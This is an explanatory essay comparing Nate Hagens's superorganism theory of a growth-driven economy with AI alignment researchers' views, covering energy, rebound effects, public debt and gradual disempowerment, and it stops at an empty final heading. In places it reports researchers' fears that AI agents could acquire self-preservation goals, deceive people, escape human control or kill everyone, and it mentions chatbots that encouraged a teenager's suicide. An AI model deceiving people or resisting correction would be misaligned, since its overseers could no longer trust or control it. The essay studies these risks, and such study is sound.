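# Nate Hagens's metacrisis view of AI compared with mainstream AI alignment thinking

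## Hagens's theory of the economy and the alignment problem

Nate Hagens is an American educator and podcast host who argues that the world economy behaves like a single organism that pursues growth with nobody in control, and that artificial intelligence (AI) speeds it up. AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. Many of its leading researchers fear that companies will build a system more capable than people and lose control of it, which could kill everyone. Hagens and these researchers agree that AI could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about what has gone wrong and therefore about what needs fixing.

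Hagens directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future (ISEOF). According to ISEOF, he worked in finance at firms including Lehman Brothers and Salomon Brothers, and has studied how energy, environment and finance are connected since 2003. He has a doctorate in natural resources, and Post Carbon Institute's *Nate Hagens* lists "Reality 101", an honors seminar he taught at the University of Minnesota. In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) calls himself "not an AI expert, not even remotely".

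### The superorganism

Hagens (2020) set out his theory in *Economics for the future*, a paper in the journal *Ecological Economics*, and gave a shorter spoken version in May 2023 at the start of a conversation about AI on his podcast, The Great Simplification. The spoken version begins with the claim that families, small businesses, corporations and states all organise themselves around profit. The paper traces this habit back some 11,000 years to the first farmers, who produced more than their group needed to eat and began to organise around the surplus, which was once grain and is now money. People pursue it with minds that evolved for other conditions. They care more about rank than absolute wealth, and they discount the future steeply. In an experiment Hagens cites, people choosing a snack for next week picked fruit over chocolate 75 percent of the time, while 70 percent of those choosing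 for today took the chocolate.

Hagens compares the economy to a flock of starlings, in which each bird follows a few simple rules (copy your neighbour, don't get too close, fly towards the centre) and the flock forms patterns that no bird planned. His rules for people are to cooperate with others to acquire a financial surplus, do what the culture approves of, and spend the surplus on comfort and fun. Billions of people living this way produce what he calls the superorganism, the world economy seen as one system that turns energy and materials into growth without anyone steering it. The needs of the system also shape what each person does. Whether such a system has a goal in any strict sense is a separate question.

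In the 2023 version, profits lead to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, though GDP also counts wages, which this version omits. GDP in turn needs energy, materials and technology, and the argument depends mostly on energy. A barrel of crude oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work and a labourer about 0.6 in a working day, so a barrel does more than 11 years of one person's work. Hagens cuts this to 4.5 years because people turn energy into work more efficiently. In 2018 the world used fossil fuels equivalent to 110 billion barrels of oil. At 4.5 years of labour per barrel, that is equivalent to about 500 billion unpaid workers, alongside some 4 billion human ones.

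Hagens uses dairy farming to show how this turns into income. Milking by hand takes 120 hours of labour per cow per year and, he estimates, earns $5 an hour. Fully automated milking takes 12 hours and 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and at five cents a kilowatt-hour the revenue per hour of labour rises to $25. On this view, much of modern prosperity comes from replacing expensive human labour with cheap energy, so a doubling or trebling of energy prices would wipe out the profits of industries such as airlines and cement.

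Hagens relies heavily on the 99.4 percent correlation between energy use and world GDP from 1965 to 2012. The correlation is weaker evidence than he suggests, because two quantities that both rise year after year will correlate closely even if one rises much more slowly. By his own figures, the energy used per dollar of GDP fell from 11 megajoules to 8 over that period. Total energy use still rose, which is better evidence for his view.

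Hagens treats money as a claim on energy, because every good or service that counts towards GDP takes some energy to produce. He grants in a footnote that money is a claim on other things too. Commercial banks create money when they lend, and the amount they lend does not depend on the amount of fuel in the ground. A debt is therefore a claim on energy that somebody has yet to supply. Hagens writes that debt grew by more than GDP in every year since 1965, both in the United States and worldwide.

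Hagens argues that interest turns this habit of growth into a requirement. A bank that lends $100 at 5 percent creates the $100 but not the $5, so borrowers as a group owe more than the loans put into circulation, and he concludes that the system must keep growing to pay. This is the weakest step in the theory, because banks spend much of the interest they receive, on salaries and dividends for instance, and the same five dollars can return to a borrower and pay the next instalment. Interest makes growth compulsory only if lenders hoard it or keep lending it out again. Hagens also argues that existing institutions are set up for growth, but this puts strong pressure on the economy to grow without making growth mathematically necessary.

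In Hagens's account, the market determines how much fuel people burn, and he calls it blind to the damage. People are using up fossil carbon, copper, aquifers and forests millions of times faster than they formed, he says, but the profits that guide everyone's choices don't reflect the loss. He argues that no one controls the market, whether billionaires, politicians or secret cabals. He describes climate change as "downstream" of the superorganism, a by-product that no policy can cure while the superorganism keeps growing.

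Hagens still expects the economy to stop growing and then contract as cheap energy and credit run short. He calls this contraction the Great Simplification, and named his podcast after it. Borrowing postpones the contraction by moving consumption from the future into the present, but makes the eventual drop steeper. In 2020, he thought leaders were unlikely to prepare for the end of growth before it came.

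The 2020 paper has little to do with AI. In it, Hagens remarked that a superorganism could in principle be superintelligent, but that this one resembled a brainless amoeba. By 2023 he was comparing AI to the turbo button in a video game, saying that AI speeds up whatever the economy is already doing. In February 2026 he went further and described AI as the superorganism "building its own cognitive layer".

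### How "metacrisis" joined the theory

The 2020 paper does not use the word metacrisis. Hagens took it up in conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism* describes as an effort to improve public sensemaking and dialogue. Metacrisis is the claim that ecological, technological and political risks share underlying causes and that people must address them together. Schmachtenberger is its best-known proponent, though he did not coin the word. *Metacrisis*, an essay on the word's history, finds the broad sense in a 2011 paper on innovation by Lane and van der Leeuw, and then in a 2015 philosophy anthology. Several later writers trace these risks to culture or the psyche, while Schmachtenberger traces them mainly to incentives.

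He is thinking especially of race dynamics, in which each competitor would accept restraint if all did, but none dares to go first. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap, and on The Great Simplification in October 2022 he illustrated it with two tribes and a forest. If one tribe spares the trees, the other will cut them and use the wealth in the next war, so both race to cut. He argued that AI developers face the same trap. A developer who studies the risks thoroughly before releasing a system loses the market to one who does not, so a developer who knows this will cut corners to keep a less scrupulous rival from winning.

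He got the phrase "multipolar trap" from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" circulated among the rationalists, an online community much concerned with existential risk from AI. Part of the metacrisis idea therefore came from the same circles as alignment research. When Schmachtenberger recommended further material on AI to Hagens's audience in 2023, he included an interview with the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

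Hagens and Schmachtenberger had begun comparing their theories two or three years before that, at a five- or six-day meeting in Washington. Hagens contributed his thinking on energy and money, and Schmachtenberger his on existential risk and AI. By October 2022 Schmachtenberger thought they were describing the same thing from different perspectives, with the multipolar trap as one property of the superorganism. Hagens accepted most of this, and by July 2024, in a roundtable on The Great Simplification (2024), he was speaking of "what we call the metacrisis or the human predicament".

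The fit is not perfect. In the 2022 talk, Schmachtenberger argued that states can solve such traps at home by making and enforcing laws, but that no equivalent exists between states. Hagens disagreed, saying he did not think foreign rivals were the reason Germany was importing coal and felling old forests to keep its industries running, or the reason Brazil was clearing rainforest for soybeans. Schmachtenberger replied that a country that stops growing loses its standing against those that continue. If rivalry drives the growth, an agreement among the rivals could in principle end it, but if Hagens is right, countries would still want more energy even if they were at peace with one another.

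### The alignment problem

Alignment researchers start from the fact that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the process on The Great Simplification in December 2025. Engineers assemble a huge number of computers holding something like a trillion numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each number, for as long as a year, in whatever direction makes the system slightly better at its task. The resulting system can talk, and nobody can say quite why. This training rewards good performance, but a system can perform well and still have picked up drives that nobody chose. Soares pointed to chatbots that had encouraged a teenager's suicide during long conversations, though they would condemn doing so if asked.

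The alignment problem is how to give AI systems the right aims, and it grows more serious as the systems grow more capable. Soares is concerned about superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, including building better AI. Such a system would pursue objectives nobody intended. Most objectives are easier to achieve if one first transforms the world, and people could not survive most transformations, so the system could kill them without hating them. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, said more bluntly on The Great Simplification in June 2025 that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he would expect it to get them.

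Both men describe an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The chatbot cases support only the first part of the argument, that training produces behaviour its makers did not want. They cannot show that a far more capable system would keep such drives and act on them on a planetary scale. Soares infers that from what capable agents in general have reason to do, and he declines to say when it might happen.

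Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth. They want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence, with governments monitoring the large concentrations of computer chips it requires.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, fears that companies are racing to build machines more powerful than people without knowing how to control them. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

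Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, fears that AI agents could acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and deceive people to protect those goals. He signed the same statement. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. It could also act as a check on systems that do pursue such goals.

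Hagens came to these ideas mainly as an interviewer. He discussed AI with Schmachtenberger in 2023 and 2024, with Leahy in June 2025, and with Soares in December 2025. In the Soares interview, he introduced extinction as arguably the "widest boundary risk" that AI creates. By a wide-boundary view, Hagens means judging a technology by all its effects, including those on ecosystems and future people, and not only by its intended result. In February 2026 he commented on "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of powerful AI and possible remedies by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Hagens was struck that the head of an AI company had published such warnings, and complained that the essay had almost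 nothing on energy, water or materials. In the same commentary he credited Tristan Harris, a technology critic and earlier guest, with pressing for agreements to constrain AI, and the two discussed the subject in March 2026.

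## Whether the economy is already misaligned

In his February 2026 commentary on Amodei's essay, Hagens called institutions "the real alignment layer". He granted that aligning AI models matters, but thought the larger problem was the organisations that deploy them and the rules those organisations work under: who pays when a system does harm, who audits it, and what happens to a company that fails the audit. He argued that most harm in the modern world comes from bad incentives and from organisations that push their costs onto others, and very little from a shortage of intelligence. This is institutional misalignment, in which the incentives of companies, markets or states lead them to harm what people value.

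Hagens does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy behaves as if it pursued growth.
2. No one controls it.
3. Growth now damages what people value, including the ecosystems they depend on.
4. A more capable tool serves whatever goals are already in place.
5. So aligning AI models without aligning institutions will fail.

Hagens credits the point about tools to Dennis Meadows, co-author of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, who had made it on Hagens's podcast almost four years earlier. The point leads him to complain that hardly anyone asks what AI is for. He said people in the field speak fluently about capability, safety and governance, but if the default purpose is growth, power and advantage, AI offers a more "direct and efficient path to the same cliff". Even Amodei's picture of a good outcome includes growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, which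 Hagens suspects is physically impossible.

### Does anything force the economy to grow?

Hagens argued in 2020 that interest on debt compels growth. If so, no reform could realign the economy without replacing the way banks create money. Jackson and Victor had already tested this claim in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’* (2015), using a computer model of an economy in which every payment is somebody's income and every debt is somebody's asset, so all money is accounted for. The model included money created as interest-bearing debt, and the economy could still settle into a state without growth. In the model, neither credit creation nor interest forced growth by itself.

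The result shows that a stationary economy is arithmetically possible, but not that real lenders would spend enough of their interest to keep one going. Defenders of the growth imperative reply that they do not. Other economists explain the pressure to grow differently. *The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* traces it to unemployment. When growth is too slow to employ everyone, people's saving habits keep interest rates above the level that would restore full employment, and the pressure to grow becomes political. A critic writing for Resilience agrees that capitalism needs growth, but thinks capital accumulation drives that need. On either explanation, people could in principle relieve the pressure, for instance by finding another way to keep everyone in work.

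In February 2026 Hagens added the argument that governments can no longer stabilise their debts by ordinary means, so they are betting on AI to produce the growth that would cover them, and may no longer be free to refuse AI. He called this partly speculation. The ecological economist Tim Jackson, in *Public debt and the post-growth challenge*, finds that stabilising public debt will be hard at any rate of growth, and that more flexible monetary and fiscal policy would give governments better options. If he is right, growth from AI may not solve the debt problem, and there are other ways to address it.

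### Goals and control

Whether the economy has a goal depends on what counts as a goal. On The Great Simplification, Soares defined intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and gave the example of someone going out for milk who takes another road if the first is closed and finds another shop if the first is closed. The world economy gets round obstacles like this only in part. Firms look for another fuel when one becomes expensive, but economies also stagnate for years without anyone finding a way out.

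Hagens's argument can hold even if the economy has only a strong tendency to grow, because that tendency is enough to make AI dangerous in the way he describes. But calling the tendency a "goal" is misleading about control. An agent with a goal has a reason to resist attempts to change that goal, whereas a tendency that arises from rules and habits may stop when people change the rules. Companies that profit from the current rules fight to keep them but sometimes lose.

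In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers stopped making nearly all of them, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can steer the economy at all. It is weaker evidence that anyone can steer it away from growth, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and people went on buying refrigerators.

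Soares's own example is nuclear war. In 1952, people who had lived through two world wars and the failure of the League of Nations had every reason to expect that nations would use whatever weapons they had, but so far nations have not fought a nuclear war. That too is a case of nations holding back from one kind of act. People have managed to forbid particular products and weapons, but no government has yet deliberately ended growth. Hagens's pessimism is therefore better founded about the economy as a whole than about superintelligence, a particular product that a few companies are trying to build.

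### Corporations as misaligned machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, makes a complaint much like Hagens's. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. But people can seldom state everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. That is why, he writes, the third wish anyone makes to a genie is to undo the first two. AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI* calls the same difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Hagens also used the myth in February 2026, when he described a system that optimises the wrong objective as "King Midas meets the Terminator".

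Russell applies the idea to companies. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he said in an interview in the NZ Herald. People gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit, he said, and it has won. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he credits a version of the comparison to the computer scientist Danny Hillis.

Russell's remedy for machines is to leave them uncertain about what people want, so that they have to learn it from how people behave. A robot that may be wrong about its owner's wishes has a reason to let the owner switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that the robot was doing something unwelcome. Russell admits that this leaves open how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people who want different things, which is as much a political question as a technical one. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with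 Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, reports that he thinks it silly to blame companies, because people wrote the rules that companies follow. Hagens is much less hopeful that anyone can rewrite those rules.

Yudkowsky thinks comparing corporations to superintelligences is more misleading than helpful. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he argues that a company outperforms an individual only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but if Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it would have played little better than the best Go player on its staff. He also argues that companies cannot think faster than their employees and often make worse strategic decisions than their chief executives would make alone.

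A corporation's staff are also human. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but the people who ran them would have balked at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. An executive who has a rival murdered risks prison, while the company collects much of the benefit. Every company also has to deal with competitors, governments and a public at least as clever as it is. A superintelligence might face none of these limits. Yudkowsky therefore calls it "derailing" to argue that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* allows the comparison in a limited sense. Corporations come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many minds together do what one could not.

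Yudkowsky's reply rebuts the claim that corporations are already superintelligences, but Hagens doesn't need that claim. Harm from companies can be serious even if it is slower and easier to survive than harm from a superintelligence. On Yudkowsky's account, companies are restrained mainly because they consist of people. That restraint may not last if companies replace those people with AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

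Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues base their whole argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) on that possibility. Of the researchers who write about alignment, they come closest to Hagens. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because they need people to run. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so most firms have to make things that people want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to respond to them less. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax, other states could also become less responsive to their citizens.

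All of this could happen without an AI seizing power. A firm that keeps humans making its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. Firms that grow rich on AI can then spend the money on lobbying and winning over the public. Governments might try to make up for lost wages by paying everyone out of AI profits, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. People could grow richer for a time while losing their say in what happens. Later, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities.

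Each AI could follow its instructions faithfully throughout, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. One of them, David Duvenaud, discussed the argument on a podcast with Rob Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, ordinary competition still creates a race to the bottom even if your own AI is perfectly aligned with you.

Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned", which Hagens would never say. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. They measure alignment by how far a system gives people what they want, whereas Hagens's wide-boundary view also counts ecosystems and future generations. An economy that sells today's consumers what they ask for while using up forests and aquifers would therefore be aligned by their measure but not by his. Hagens expects AI to intensify what the economy already does, while Kulveit and colleagues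 expect it to remove a protection people still have, which is that employers need human minds and have to pay for them. Their account does explain why Hagens's "cognitive layer" would matter so much, since fossil fuels replaced human muscle but left that protection in place.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to the people who own the capital. If the systems do earn income, governments can tax it. He expects power to become concentrated among very few people, but finds it hard to see how presidents and company heads with truthful, superintelligent advisers would let themselves lose power too. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

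Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how it spends them. He argued that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant, and that its AI systems would serve the institution. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power through a quiet drift, since Charles I was beheaded. Davidson's objection is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but the majority would lose it on either account.

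In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would check it, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and major conflict over AI to break out, perhaps before the worst harm occurs. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to go through it. The criticism also applies to Hagens, because a system that nobody controls can still meet resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think AI would weaken it by making strikes, votes and protests less effective. History is a poor guide here because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every role at once.

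### Hagens and Soares on obedient AI

When Soares came on The Great Simplification in December 2025, Hagens suggested to him that the alignment problem was "nested". The first question was whether the people in charge of AI wanted what was good for humanity and the biosphere, which Hagens doubted, and the second was whether the AI would do what they wanted. Soares divided the problem into three levels: whether people are trying to do good, whether those who are trying are wise enough to ask for something that turns out well, and whether the AI will do what people ask, whatever that is.

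Soares thinks nobody knows how to secure the last of these. He said that if a company could build a powerful AI that followed instructions exactly, humanity would face a hard problem over who instructs it and what they ask for, but that would be "so much better than the problem we actually have". He argued that training a mind to hit a target tends to give it drives towards things that only happened to accompany the target. For example, evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, but people invented birth control. He compared today's engineers to alchemists in the year 1100 trying to turn lead into gold. Nuclear physicists later showed that this is possible, but the alchemists were nowhere near it.

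Hagens adopted some of this thinking. In February 2026 he credited Yudkowsky and Soares with the phrase "grown, not built", and said he had not understood the point until he read their work. He said a grown system might do its task and still break the world around it. He also said that "good intentions are not a control mechanism", so promises to use AI for good no longer convinced him.

This is in tension with the point he took from Meadows. A tool amplifies its owner's priorities only while it does what the owner wants, and in the same talk Hagens called the idea of AI as a tool a fairy tale. A superintelligence with its own aims would not speed up the superorganism for long, because it would pursue those aims instead of growth. Hagens can keep both ideas if they apply at different times, with AI obedient enough to accelerate growth today and perhaps uncontrollable later.

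Hagens's differences with Soares become clearer when cases are separated by whether institutions' goals are good and whether the AI obeys. If the goals are good and the AI obeys, neither position implies catastrophe, but Soares would still ask whether people were wise enough to request the right things, and Hagens would ask whether their plans fit within physical limits.

Hagens's argument implies that if the goals are bad and the AI obeys, companies and states will damage the living world faster. In that case, Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will permanently lose their influence. Bengio, like Davidson, fears that whoever controls such a system could dominate everyone else, and that competition between companies and between countries will lead them to neglect safety. Soares accepts that the result could be ugly, but he is optimistic that humanity can muddle through anything that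 doesn't kill it. This is the weakest part of his ranking, because muddling through takes people with enough power to correct mistakes, and Soares himself told Hagens that automating all labour would remove the power most people have over society.

If instead the goals are good but a superintelligence does not follow them, Soares predicts extinction, no matter who built it or how good their intentions were. Hagens's remarks about good intentions commit him to accepting this danger, though not to Soares's certainty about it. Better courts, regulators and boards could not make such a machine safe, but they might stop anyone from building it until somebody knew how to control it.

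Hagens and Soares both think the world is heading roughly toward bad goals and a disobedient AI, but they disagree about timing. Soares expects a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, to kill everyone before the slower harms of growth have fully developed. Hagens told him he found it hard to imagine AI keeping its electricity supply while supply chains, credit and international cooperation were all becoming more fragile. Soares answered that such a collapse would probably give people more time, and that he would happily take it.

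Hagens and mainstream alignment researchers disagree mainly about which failure comes first and which one people could survive. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is close, putting institutional reform ahead of the control problem makes sense only if the reform stops it from being built. If it is far off, obedient AI could serve economic growth for decades, and better alignment techniques would not help prevent the damage Hagens describes. He is right in the modest sense that aligning models is not sufficient, and Kulveit and colleagues reach that conclusion without his theory of energy and debt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts both dangers in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks things could go wrong earlier and faster in other ways, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails, and that gradual disempowerment would still threaten humanity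 if it survived those failures.

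## What AI speeds up: resource use or AI itself

Hagens expects AI to make the economy use fuel, metals and forests faster, while alignment researchers fear that it will speed up AI research itself, until systems improve faster than people can check them.

### The Jevons paradox

When Hagens compared AI to a turbo button in 2023, he meant that it would make existing processes more efficient and so, directly or indirectly, release more carbon. In a May 2025 commentary, he called AI "a larger straw". He argued that if AI improves nuclear power or mineral extraction, people will use up the remaining resources sooner, which he called a "giant backfire effect".

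His reason is the Jevons paradox, a rebound in demand so large that greater efficiency raises total energy use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after observing that better steam engines had increased coal use by making steam power cheap enough that many more people wanted it. In the 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger added that cheaper energy makes new industries profitable, and those industries need energy too.

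The relation behind the paradox is simple:

energy use = energy services ÷ efficiency

Energy services are the things people want energy for, such as miles driven or rooms heated. If efficiency doubles and services stay the same, energy use halves. It rises only if services more than double. Economists measure how demand responds with an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which demand for a service grows when its cost falls by 1 percent. If energy is the whole cost of the service, the Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1.

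On The Great Simplification in 2023, Hagens said that energy efficiency had risen 36 percent since 1990 and energy use 63 percent. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.63 gives 2.22, so energy services must have grown by about 122 percent. If efficiency alone had caused that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.6, far above the threshold.

But world population grew by about half over the same period, and incomes also rose. If services would have grown by 122 percent anyway, energy use would have risen by 122 percent without the efficiency gains, instead of 63 percent, and efficiency would have cut consumption by more than a quarter. Hagens's figures are as consistent with this explanation as with his own, so they do not show that efficiency caused the increase.

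Hagens named no source for these figures in the conversation. The same two figures appear in GEO ExPro's *Jevons paradox*, a magazine column that also gives no source and measures efficiency by the energy used per unit of GDP. If the 36 percent is a fall in that ratio, efficiency rose by 56 percent and services by about 155 percent, which implies an elasticity of 2.1. Efficiency measured this way also improves when an economy moves from steelmaking to banking, even if no machine becomes more efficient. The column uses the numbers to argue that the world needs more energy, including more from oil and gas, which is roughly the opposite of what Hagens concludes from them.

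### Rebound and decoupling

To calculate the rebound effect, economists try to estimate how much energy people would have used without the efficiency gain. The rebound is the part of the expected saving that is lost because greater efficiency raises demand. If better boilers should save 100 units of gas but save only 40, the rebound is 60 percent. A rebound above 100 percent is called a Jevons paradox.

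Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence for whole economies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021) and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. They also found that the models behind most global energy forecasts leave out many of the causes of rebound. In *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?* (2022), Berner and colleagues used statistical models of France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States and estimated rebounds of 78 to 101 percent within two years.

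Fix (2024) goes further in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, surveying cases of backfire and concluding that efficiency generally helps technology to spread, so that people use more resources. Garrett (2014), in *Rebound, Backfire, and the Jevons Paradox*, calls efficiency the driving force behind growing energy consumption, but acknowledges that many economists expect only a weak rebound. Like Hagens's figures, such surveys have difficulty showing that efficiency causes consumption to grow, because the two can rise together for other reasons. The better estimates of rebound are high but mostly below 100 percent. They support Hagens's practical conclusion that efficiency alone saves little, but not his claim that it increases consumption.

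An economy can also grow while its emissions fall, because a country can change its fuels as well as its machines. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, found 11 rich countries that did this with carbon dioxide between 2013 and 2019, even after counting the emissions from making their imports. At those rates, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent. The world as a whole has not cut its emissions while its economy has grown. According to GEO ExPro, global energy use rose by about 20 percent between 2010 and 2023, and fossil fuels supplied nearly 80 percent of the increase.

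Hagens objects to efficiency only under some conditions. In 2023 he said that once growth ends, efficiency will stop contributing to the Jevons paradox and become very useful, because people will need to do more with less. The same reasoning applies under a legal limit on total fuel use, where a more efficient engine lets people travel more without burning more oil.

### The electricity AI uses and the energy it could save

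AI may be a current example of rebound. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (April 2026) that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Data centres still used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3 percent. More people are using AI, and for heavier work, such as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The IEA expects data-centre consumption to double by 2030 and consumption at AI-focused centres to triple.

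The IEA estimates data centres' share of world electricity demand at 1.5 percent in 2025 and about 3 percent in 2030. The 2030 share is about 950 terawatt-hours, slightly more than Japan uses today. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), from November, reports the latest figure, which is slightly higher at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 in the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario.

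Cheaper computing probably explains a good part of this growth, since few people could afford to run agents all day at the old cost per task. But the systems can also now do things that nobody could buy before, and these new abilities would have raised demand even without better chips.

Even at 3 percent of electricity use, data centres would account for well under 1 percent of the energy that households and businesses consume, because electricity supplies only about a fifth of that energy. Hagens's argument therefore depends mainly on how AI affects resource use in the rest of the economy.

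The IEA found that proven uses of AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points for firms in energy-intensive industries. It also estimated that existing applications, if widely adopted, could save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year and free 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity. The sector has not yet adopted them widely, largely because it lacks digital skills and data. These estimates don't settle the argument with Hagens, because a steelmaker that spends less on energy can sell cheaper steel, and people may then buy more of it.

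Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, called AI an "energy maker" as well as an energy taker, because technology companies are paying for new kinds of power station. Data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by April 2026. Birol considers this good news, but Hagens used better nuclear power as an example of the larger straw, because he expects a growing economy to use new energy on top of the old. Whether reactors replace gas plants or add to them depends much more on energy policy than on AI.

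### Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year

Hagens said in February 2026 that the economy would double every five to ten years at the 10 to 20 percent annual growth that Amodei foresees. The correct figures are 7.3 years at 10 percent and 3.8 years at 20 percent. After 25 years, the economy would be about 11 times its present size at 10 percent growth and 95 times at 20 percent.

The usual reply is that GDP measures value, and value can grow faster than material use. A drug that cures a disease may contain no more material than one that fails. If AI mainly produces better medicines, designs and software, much of the growth could be in knowledge.

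An economy could in principle grow without using more energy, but its energy use per dollar of GDP would have to fall very fast. Hagens said in 2023 that people become about 1.1 percent more efficient in their use of energy each year. With that rate of improvement, an economy growing by 10 percent a year would double its energy use roughly every eight years. To keep its energy use level, it would have to cut the energy used per dollar of GDP by about 9 percent every year, or by about 17 percent if it grew at 20 percent. No large economy has sustained anything close to that. People who grow rich from software also tend to spend some of the money on things that use energy, such as houses and flights.

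Hagens has a strong case against growth at these rates continuing for many decades. His case against a single decade of it is weaker, because one or two doublings might come largely from work that needs little material. AI might also find better energy sources, though cleaner energy does not supply copper or restore forests.

### The macroeconomic trap

Hagens uses the term "macroeconomic trap" for the bet that indebted governments are making on AI. He drew the idea from remarks at Davos in January 2026 by the financier Ken Griffin and others, who he thought were saying what many insiders already believed about the dollar and the bond markets. In his view, higher interest rates would make the debt unpayable. If AI produces a new surplus in time, the financial system survives in some altered form. Otherwise, governments may fail because they have promised more than the physical economy can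 provide. He considers this plausible but partly speculative.

In May 2025, Hagens thought a currency, bond or geopolitical crisis would probably arrive before superintelligence, but nine months later he saw the fear of a debt crisis as a reason for building AI faster. In *7 Ways Growth Ends*, an October 2026 episode of The Great Simplification, he argued that debt and innovation can hide physical limits for a time, so financial claims keep growing while the resources behind them become harder to reach.

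The arithmetic of public debt supports part of the argument. Debt shrinks relative to GDP if economic growth exceeds the interest rate by enough to cover the deficit before interest. If a government owes a year's GDP and its deficit before interest is 3 percent of GDP, it needs growth about 3 percentage points above its interest rate. Amodei's growth rates would easily be high enough if interest rates stayed where they are.

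Growth from AI might not rescue the public finances. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. Governments also raise much of their revenue from wages, which AI may replace. Forecasts of the growth vary widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise American GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035. That estimate may be too low, because AI has improved a lot since then, but the gain would have to be many times larger for AI to rescue the public finances by itself.

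The trap is also a claim about motives, and the evidence for that claim is thin. Hagens himself mentions rivalry with China as another reason Washington supports AI. According to the IEA, five technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, driven by data centres, and planned to spend 75 percent more in 2026. These companies hope to profit from AI, and they would have that motive even if governments had no debt. Public debt does not explain the boom, though it may make governments less willing to restrain these companies.

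### AI that speeds up AI research

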